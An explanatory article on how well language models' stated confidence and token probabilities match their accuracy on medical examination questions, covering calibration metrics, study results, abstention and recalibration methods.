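# Calibration, expressed uncertainty and abstention in language-model answers to medical questions

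## What calibration, discrimination and abstention mean for a medical answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Clinicians and patients now ask such programs medical questions. A model can also signal how likely its answer is to be right, through a percentage in its reply, the probability it computes for its chosen answer, the agreement among repeated answers, or hedged wording. Research on calibration examines whether these signals match how often the answers are right, while research on abstention examines when a model should give no answer.

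*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented consultation. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model replies that these are signs of appendicitis, proposes immediate surgery, and gives its confidence as 98 out of 100. The patient then mentions watery diarrhoea about five times a day, and the model changes its diagnosis to a urinary tract infection, with a confidence of 95.

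The 98 is useful only if about 98 of every 100 answers the model gives that score are right. This is a property of many answers, so no single case can confirm or refute it. The score also doesn't have that meaning by default. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on examination questions. They asked for a score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain") and divided it by 100 to get a probability. They did not tell the models that answers scored 80 should be right 80% of the time, and they caution that models may use the scale differently.

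Confidence in an answer can differ from the probability that the patient has the disease. The two are the same if the question asks what this patient has, because "appendicitis" is then right exactly when the patient has appendicitis. But examination questions usually ask for the most likely diagnosis. If the findings leave a 40% chance of appendicitis and no more than 20% for anything else, a well-informed model can be almost certain that "appendicitis" is the right answer, even though the patient probably has something else. A clinician who took that near-certainty as the chance of disease would be too quick to operate.

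A model's confidence depends on how its developers trained it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The usual penalty for a bad prediction is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate this standard result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Pretraining therefore encourages calibration. The later stages, called post-training, are instruction tuning on example conversations, training on answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. These stages can reward a confident tone or a correct final answer without rewarding accurate probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that post-training damages calibration even where it improves accuracy,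 but this is a position paper that relies on earlier experiments.

### Measuring the signal

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence p between 0 and 1:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can check this at every p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

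ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

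AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ P(scores equal)

Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right.

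Two imaginary models show how far these measures can diverge. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 800 right answers | 80% | 100% |
| Confidence on the 200 wrong answers | 80% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.162 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help find the errors. Any threshold would withhold all of its answers or none. Model B's 100% answers are all right, but its 90% answers are all wrong. That is a gap of 0.9 on a fifth of the answers, which gives a calibration error of 0.18. Model B still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so withholding answers below 95% would stop all 200 errors and no right answers. A patient who reads Model B's percentages without such a rule is worse off, because every wrong answer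 comes with a reassuring 90%.

The Brier scores are almost equal because the Brier score mixes both properties. With one bin per confidence value, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy times the error rate, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A has reliability 0 and resolution 0. Model B has reliability 0.162 and resolution 0.16, so the penalty for its poor calibration almost cancels the benefit of its excellent sorting.

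Real systems come close to both extremes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, none of them medical. On 842 questions, confidence stated in set phrases had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins). It also had half the resolution and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. Like Model A, stated confidence kept its ECE low by staying near the overall share of right answers. The opposite pattern appears in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), on questions about medical images: GPT-4.1-Mini ranked its answers competitively, yet its ECE exceeded 0.39 under every method of computing confidence. And on 2,522 questions in the style of the US licensing examination, Bentegeac,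 Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, found nearly equal Brier scores for GPT-4o's stated confidence and its token probability, 0.10 and 0.09, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.87. (Their abstract gives 0.68 for the stated figure.)

There is some disagreement about which measure should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems right when a person reads the number. A system that only needs a cut-off can do without calibrated percentages, and *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* recommends discrimination for abstention thresholds and calibration for display to clinicians. Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. With enough marked answers, a developer could relabel Model B's 90% as 0% and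 obtain a perfect signal, but no relabelling can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones.

On small test sets, binned ECE is positive by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model. If such a model puts ten answers in a bin at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about ten percentage points. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about one point. Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins, because ECE takes the absolute value of each. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 items and 15 bins, and the measured ECE was systematically large. They found less bias when each bin held the same number of items.

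Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE) most when the true error is small. For a badly calibrated model, the inflation can be modest. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), one DeepSeek model's mean ECE on a non-medical test of gender bias fell only from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500. Boie and colleagues had 100 questions per medical specialty for each model, and report mean ECEs from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 90% confidence to all 100 answers would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, and more if its answers fell into several bins. The figure for skin may therefore be largely noise, but chance is a less plausible explanation for 0.141.

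### Reasons for doubt

None of these measures shows why an answer is doubtful, and the appropriate response depends on the reason. Sometimes the model lacks knowledge that a textbook may supply. In that case, a better-trained model, or the same model with access to the textbook, would answer correctly.

Sometimes the question lacks the information needed to answer it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has been tired for two months and seems to be short of iron. Further blood tests may reveal coeliac disease, an autoimmune condition that impairs iron absorption. No amount of medical knowledge would make it possible to diagnose the disease reliably from the tiredness alone.

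In other cases medicine has no settled answer, because trials are missing or competent specialists disagree. More facts about the patient may not help, and an accurate reply would describe the disagreement. These questions also make scoring less reliable, since a model can lose marks for giving an answer that differs from a disputable key. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous keys are one possible cause of the poor results in social and preventive medicine, but they did not test this.

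Machine-learning papers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or retrieval can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input and cannot be reduced. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify both under-specified questions and questions with several valid answers as aleatoric, and recommend abstaining on both. This approach suits a fixed test item better than a consultation, where the model can ask questions. In a second version of Ren and colleagues' appendicitis case, the model asks about diarrhoea, after which its confidence is 60. It then asks whether anyone else is ill, learns that the patient's wife and daughter fell sick after the same restaurant lunch, and diagnoses acute gastroenteritis with a confidence of 90.

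Missing knowledge and missing information also overlap in practice. Li and colleagues judge whether evidence is sufficient by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same case notes can be enough for one model but not another.

### Declining to answer

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. The system as a whole defers when it passes the question to a person, usually because confidence has fallen below a threshold. In 2017, Guo and colleagues described deferral in medicine, with control passing to human doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. Deferral can get the patient an answer, which abstention alone does not, but it requires somebody to be available to give one.

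Refusal on policy grounds differs from abstention due to uncertainty. A model may decline to state a lethal dose because its developer's rules forbid it, even if it could give the correct figure. Such a refusal does not indicate how likely the model's answer was to be correct, so an evaluation that counts every non-answer as abstention will overstate how well the model identifies questions it is likely to get wrong.

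Any rule for withholding answers has a cost. As Boie and colleagues point out, a rule that stops more confident errors also withholds more right answers, and no single threshold suits every use. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the answered questions together with coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. (In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers, coverage means the share of sets that contain the right one.)

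### The examination questions behind most measurements

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of multiple-choice questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built one of them, MedQA, from real and mock licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 for testing. Each question has one right option and three wrong ones, and many describe a patient at length. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture is negative. The options are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (correct), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

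Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered 193,155 questions from Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 tokens, compared with 117 in the English part of MedQA. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) quotes a typical question, about which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes. A confidence score that works on MedMCQA has therefore been shown to work mainly on short questions, many of them about a single fact.

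Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because the model gives one letter, which can be checked against a key. The format also removes much of the uncertainty of a clinical answer. The man with painful urination could have gonorrhoea, which a clinician would consider, but it is not among the options. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is only guessing should report 25% confidence. That minimum no longer applies when the model must name the diagnosis without a list. Pal and colleagues removed questions that had no best answer, which excluded some of the areas where medicine is unsettled. Because every remaining question has a keyed answer, abstaining never earns a mark under ordinary accuracy scoring.

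A model can also choose the correct answer for bad reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of open models on the Spanish residency examination, counts the correctly answered questions on which the model rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. Ordinary scoring treats these answers as correct, and so does every calibration measure computed from it. Ren and colleagues moved closer to clinical practice by removing the options from MedQA cases, requiring a free-text diagnosis, and revealing each case in six steps, from a single sentence to the full report. The model must therefore answer without options and, before the last step, with incomplete information, but somebody must then judge whether its diagnosis is correct.

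## Confidence that models state in numbers

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. This doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works with any commercial model, and it produces a number that a clinician or patient can read directly.

### How researchers ask for the number

Many researchers ask a model for its answer and a numerical confidence in the same output. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had each model choose one of four options and give a percentage for each, with the percentages adding up to 100. Other prompts ask for a number only for the chosen answer.

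Researchers can also ask for confidence in a second call, which shows the model the question again with its own answer attached. Boie and colleagues first told the model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to explain its answer and give an option letter. Their second prompt repeated all this and asked the model to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer". The model was told to rate uncertainty, but a high score on their scale means certainty. A model that followed the instruction rather than the scale would give low scores to the answers it was most confident in, although the low calibration errors they measured suggest that this was rare.

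When a model rates an answer in a second call, its stated confidence can depend on whose answer it appears to be rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn of a chat. They tested six open models on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

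Calibration was better when the answer appeared in the user's turn, but the study design favoured this result. The researchers asked about all four options of every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong and lower confidence usually improved calibration. The same reduction in confidence could make a model underconfident if nine in ten of its answers are right. Boie and colleagues' printed template runs the question, answer and request together, so their models probably received the answer as part of a user's message.

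Rewording the prompt has not reliably improved calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several prompts on questions about medical images, using small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Asking the model to reason step by step helped little or not at all, and most other prompts did no better than a plain request. The one that did better asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each.

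### Why the numbers cluster

When a model states a confidence of 95%, it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its reply, by computing probabilities for the next token and selecting one. This process does not include checking how often the model's earlier answers at 95% were right.

The confidence a model states as a number can carry information about its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports experiments that altered or blocked parts of a model's internal computation. The model formed a representation of confidence just after its answer, before it wrote any number, and this representation explained variation in the stated confidence that token probabilities did not. But the stated number may represent something other than the chance that the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026)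 had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision substantially better than it predicted correctness.

Models also tend to state the same few high, round numbers. Bentegeac and colleagues note that models usually state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in steps of five, and suggest that the models imitate the way people express confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured this in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of all the confidence values it stated. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

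Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five still made up 77% of GPT-5.2's reports. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' reports clustered more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range. This suggests that the choice of number depends partly on which numerals are common in the training text.

The paper's results on how well the scores rank answers are harder to accept. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of them, almost the same as its accuracy on all questions (78%). If these figures describe one pool of answers, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.6, because so many right and wrong answers share the top score. The paper reports 0.79. Its averaging over three tests may explain part of the discrepancy. However, its recommendation to use a scale of 0 to 20 rests on related ranking measures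 and needs independent confirmation.

Clinical tests show the same clustering. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist radiographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, and its mean confidence was 90.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which asked models about radiology reports, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84%. The strongest correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.124.

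A model with confidence scores this clustered resembles the hypothetical Model A. Its ECE can be low by chance, but a confidence threshold does little to separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Omar and colleagues tested twelve models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. None of the models was newer than mid-2024. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, for a total of 1,965. The three versions of each question test much the same knowledge, so the sample is less informative than 1,965 separate questions would be.

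Models with higher accuracy tended to state lower confidence (r = −0.40, P = .001). GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident on average. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, answered 46% correctly with a mean confidence of 76%.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. The P value is consistent with a calculation from 60 data points, one for each model in each specialty, and the five points from each model are not independent. The twelve model averages in the paper's table give a correlation of about −0.43, but with only twelve points, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in six. It is therefore uncertain whether weaker models are generally more confident. The data do show that high average confidence did not indicate an accurate model.

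In this study, the models were hardly less confident when they were wrong, which matters to a clinician who uses a single model. According to the abstract, the gap between mean confidence on right and wrong answers ranged from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but in the paper's table it ranges from −1.9 to 5.9. Four of the twelve models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, with standard deviations of about 15 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60. Bentegeac and colleagues measured 0.70 for the same model with different questions and a different prompt, which is better but still leaves many errors with high scores.

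### Six models across twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues tested six newer models, from 2024 and 2025, on the same 2,000 MedMCQA questions, with 100 drawn at random from each of 20 specialties. They looked at each specialty separately. The table gives the averages over the specialties, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 (4.7) | 0.060 (0.019) |
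| GPT-5 | 91.1 (4.3) | 0.063 (0.030) |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 (4.7) | 0.091 (0.038) |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 (4.9) | 0.092 (0.040) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 (3.3) | 0.094 (0.034) |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 (6.5) | 0.127 (0.063) |

In this study, more accurate models were not consistently better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration, which Boie and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first for calibration, but its lead of 0.003 over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful with 100 questions per specialty. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 answers evenly over confidence levels of 75%, 85% and 95%, its measured ECE would average nearly 0.05 by chance.

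These figures also look less impressive when compared with a constant confidence score. If a program copied Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and gave each one a confidence of 90%, its ECE in each specialty would be the distance between its accuracy there and 90%. Given a mean accuracy of 88.6% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points, that distance averages at most √(1.4² + 4.7²), or 4.9 points. The program's average ECE would therefore be at most 0.049, compared with 0.060 for the model's own confidence scores. The same calculation favours a constant 90% for all six models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 90% was chosen with knowledge of the results and because chance error inflates ECE less with one confidence value than with several. But a constant score can't identify doubtful answers, so a low ECE on this test does not show that a model can identify them.

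The paper's main text doesn't report an AUROC, which would show how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, though a supplementary figure plots confidence for both. A separate study, *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, found no significant correlation between stated confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. Judging by its P values, it used only about a hundred questions per model, too few to rule out a modest relationship.

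An ECE of 0.10 does not imply confidently wrong recommendations in "at least one in ten decisions", although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 because it is too cautious. If it stated 90% instead, its ECE would be 0, but one answer in ten would still be wrong at 90% confidence. The claim also conflicts with their own table, where Gemini 2.5 has an ECE of 0.094 and got 9.6% of the questions wrong in total. Even if it was confident in every wrong answer, fewer than one in ten of its answers were confidently wrong.

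The quantity they had in mind can be counted directly. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, define an unsafe confident error rate for a chosen threshold τ:

UCER(τ) = (number of wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ) / N

In one study of 500 MedMCQA questions, where the models gave their answer and confidence in the same output, GPT-5 stated slightly less confidence than its accuracy of 82% to 84% warranted, while GPT-4o was overconfident. Boie and colleagues also found GPT-5 better calibrated than GPT-4o, though GPT-5's accuracy was about eight points higher in their test. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the cause of the accuracy difference is unclear.

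#### Differences between specialties

Skin had the lowest mean ECE (0.041) and the highest accuracy, while social and preventive medicine had the highest mean ECE (0.141) and the lowest accuracy. We would expect this pattern if models state similar confidence in every specialty while their accuracy varies. A clinician could then see the same 90 or 95 in both fields, with no warning that the number is less reliable in social and preventive medicine.

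The threefold difference probably overstates the contrast, because it compares the best and worst of 20 specialties, chosen after the results were known, and such extremes are partly luck. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 3.2 points between samples of 100 questions, compared with an observed standard deviation of 4.7. Averaging over six models does not remove the problem, because all six answered the same questions, so five faulty answer keys in one specialty could count against every model. Boie and colleagues also did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so the result may reflect the MedMCQA questions as much as the medical fields.

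### Models released in 2026

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) report the most detailed measurement of a 2026 model's stated confidence on medical questions in *Jev in Medicine*. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a reference for another system and asked it to give an answer and a probability for every option in a single output. The table shows GPT-6 Sol's results on three benchmarks at its default reasoning setting. MetaMedQA consists of licensing-examination questions, some of them altered so that none of the medical options is right. PubMedQA asks for a yes, no or maybe based on a research abstract. DiagnosisArena offers four diagnoses for difficult published cases. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.

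| | MetaMedQA | PubMedQA | DiagnosisArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,373 | 500 | 915 |
| Accuracy | 82.7% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| Mean confidence | 97.3% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| ECE | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.084 |
| AUROC | 0.801 | 0.732 | 0.768 |
| Wrong with confidence of 90% or more, share of all questions | 13% | 10% | 6% |

GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on all three tests, but its confidence scores appear to have ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than those in Omar and colleagues' study. On MetaMedQA, 57 of the 93 answers it gave with confidence below 90% were wrong. Sending those 93 to a clinician would be efficient but would miss 180 of the 237 errors. Catching many more would require a threshold well above 90%.

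The altered questions account for much of the overconfidence on MetaMedQA. They make up 277 of the 1,373 questions and 178 of the 237 errors. GPT-6 Sol was right on 94.6% of the remaining questions, so its mean confidence there was at most 5.4 points above its accuracy. DiagnosisArena has no altered questions but still shows a gap of eight points. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test once with a single prompt and describe their findings as preliminary.

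*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosing autoimmune blistering diseases of the mouth from images, using 200 responses from each. Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's 0.083, but their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109. Overconfidence of 25 points would usually give a higher Brier score, so Claude was probably underconfident. Gemini is better by ECE alone, but the Brier scores give no clear reason to choose either model.

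Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) suggests that some newer models are better calibrated than their predecessors. ECE fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking of models also differs from that on MedMCQA, where Boie and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 almost level. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.110 and GPT-5 in its standard setting had 0.067.

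## Token probabilities as a measure of confidence

Before a language model writes the letter of its answer to a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for every option letter. A developer who can read those probabilities has a confidence score without making an extra call or asking the model to rate itself. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas models tend to state their confidence as one of a few round numbers.

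### From logits to option probabilities

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum includes every token being considered. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can restrict the sum to the option letters, so that the options' probabilities add up to 1. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. These add up to 65.7, so A's probability is 54.6 / 65.7, or 0.83.

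Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature T, stretches or shrinks those differences:

| Option | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A is the top option at every temperature, but its probability ranges from 0.58 to 0.98. A developer can therefore change a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. (Developers also set a temperature when a model generates text. A high value makes unlikely tokens more common in the output, and a value of 0 makes the model pick the most probable token every time.)

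### How well token probabilities rank examination answers

Bentegeac and colleagues, whose GPT-4o results are reported above, compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models. Their prompt asked for an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed template and nothing else. They took the letter's probability from the API and didn't rescale it so that the options' probabilities summed to 1, because they wanted the simplest measure available to users. The table shows the AUROCs on 2,522 MedQA questions from the United States, and the token-probability cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

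| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Best cut-off, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% |

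In every model, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, by 0.14 to 0.26. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1-70b. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but its token probability did so slightly better than GPT-4's token probability.

The cut-offs are high because the raw probabilities are close to 1. GPT-4o's cut-off rounds to 100%, and 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones score above it. Answers on both sides of such a cut-off could round to 100%, so software that uses one has to compare the unrounded values.

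The smaller models' high raw probabilities are also poorly calibrated. Bentegeac and colleagues measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that sets its bins according to how the scores are distributed. The error was below 10% for GPT-4o but above 30% for GPT-3.5 and above 40% for Phi-3-Mini. Brier scores for token probability ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, so Gemma's raw probabilities were worse than a constant guess. They still separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.74, which makes them a good candidate for recalibration.

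Both stated confidence and token probability separated correct from incorrect answers better in the more accurate models, so they were less informative in the weaker models, where users need them most. On 3,413 questions from mainland China, the token-probability AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. The researchers suggest that these small models saw little Chinese text in training. If so, the same lack of knowledge made both their answers and their token probabilities less reliable, and a threshold chosen on English questions would give false reassurance on Chinese ones.

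The entropy of the option probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread, had the same AUROC as the answer letter's own probability in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, did worse than the letter's probability, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.84 in Llama 3.1-70b. Most of the reply was template wording unrelated to the medical question, which probably diluted the information from the answer letter.

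Changes to the prompt had little effect. Adding three worked examples raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1-8b, but made no clear difference for the other models. The researchers also found no difference between basic-science and clinical questions, but that comparison needs rechecking because several of the printed AUROCs lie outside their confidence intervals.

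All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and stated confidence may have improved since. In tests by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, which is within the range given above for token probabilities. The questions differ, so this doesn't show that stated confidence has caught up, but the advantage of token probabilities may differ in size in current models.

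### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

A developer can recalibrate a trained model's confidence scores without changing the model. The developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's confidence on each, and fits a rule that converts the raw scores into better-calibrated ones.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, fits a single number. It picks the T that gives the right options the highest probability overall, by minimising

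−(1/N) × Σ log p_T(right option)

over the N labelled questions. An overconfident model gets a T above 1, and an underconfident one gets a T below 1. The developer doesn't need the logits themselves if the interface returns the probabilities of all the options, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result.

Temperature scaling never changes the top answer to a question, but it can change which of two questions has the more probable top answer. Suppose one question has two plausible options with logits 2 apart, and another has a top option with a logit 3.3 above each of three others. At T = 1, the second question's top answer has the higher probability (0.90 against 0.88), but at T = 2, the first question's does (0.73 against 0.63). The AUROC can therefore rise or fall slightly.

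Temperature scaling also applies one temperature to every question, so it can't correct a model whose low scores are too high and whose high scores are too low. Isotonic regression can, because it assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. For example, four equal groups of answers might have token probabilities of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, with 50%, 62%, 58% and 85% of the answers right. The drop from 62% to 58% breaks the assumption, so the method averages the two middle groups, giving corrected scores of 50%, 60%, 60% and 85%.

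Merging creates ties, which reduces discrimination somewhat. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports that this slightly lowered AUROC in predictions of sepsis, gastric cancer and acute leukaemia. The language models' raw probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, and their Brier scores were very poor. After correction, the scores were level with those of the best uncorrected conventional models.

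In that study, Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, squeezed the probabilities into a narrow band, near 0.5 for gastric cancer and lower for the two rarer outcomes. A decision threshold outside such a band treats every patient alike. For gastric cancer and leukaemia, Platt calibration made the predictions less useful for clinical decisions than leaving them uncorrected. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, gave the best overall results.

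*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* is the broadest biomedical test of correction, covering nine models and 13 datasets. The tasks included extracting relations between biomedical terms and identifying the population, intervention and outcome of a trial. The researchers took confidence from the models' own statements, agreement between repeated answers, or a hybrid of the two. None of these is a token probability, but the corrections apply to any confidence score. The researchers measured calibration with Flex-ECE, a version of ECE that gives partial credit to partly correct answers.

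Before correction, the average calibration error was 42.0% for stated confidence, 27.3% for agreement and 44.2% for the hybrid. Isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, reduced the best averages to between 0.1% and 4.1%. However, as with the imaginary Model A, a low calibration error doesn't show that the scores can identify wrong answers.

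#### Why the labelled data must resemble the data in use

A correction learns how often answers with a given score were right in one set of questions. That frequency depends on how hard the questions were. In odds form,

odds(right | score) = odds(right) × P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)

Suppose a score of 0.9 is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If the model gets 80% of the labelled questions right, its overall odds of being right are 4 to 1, and its odds on answers with that score are 12 to 1, or 92%. In a clinic with harder questions, where the model is right half the time, the same score means odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, but a display corrected using the labelled questions would still show 92%.

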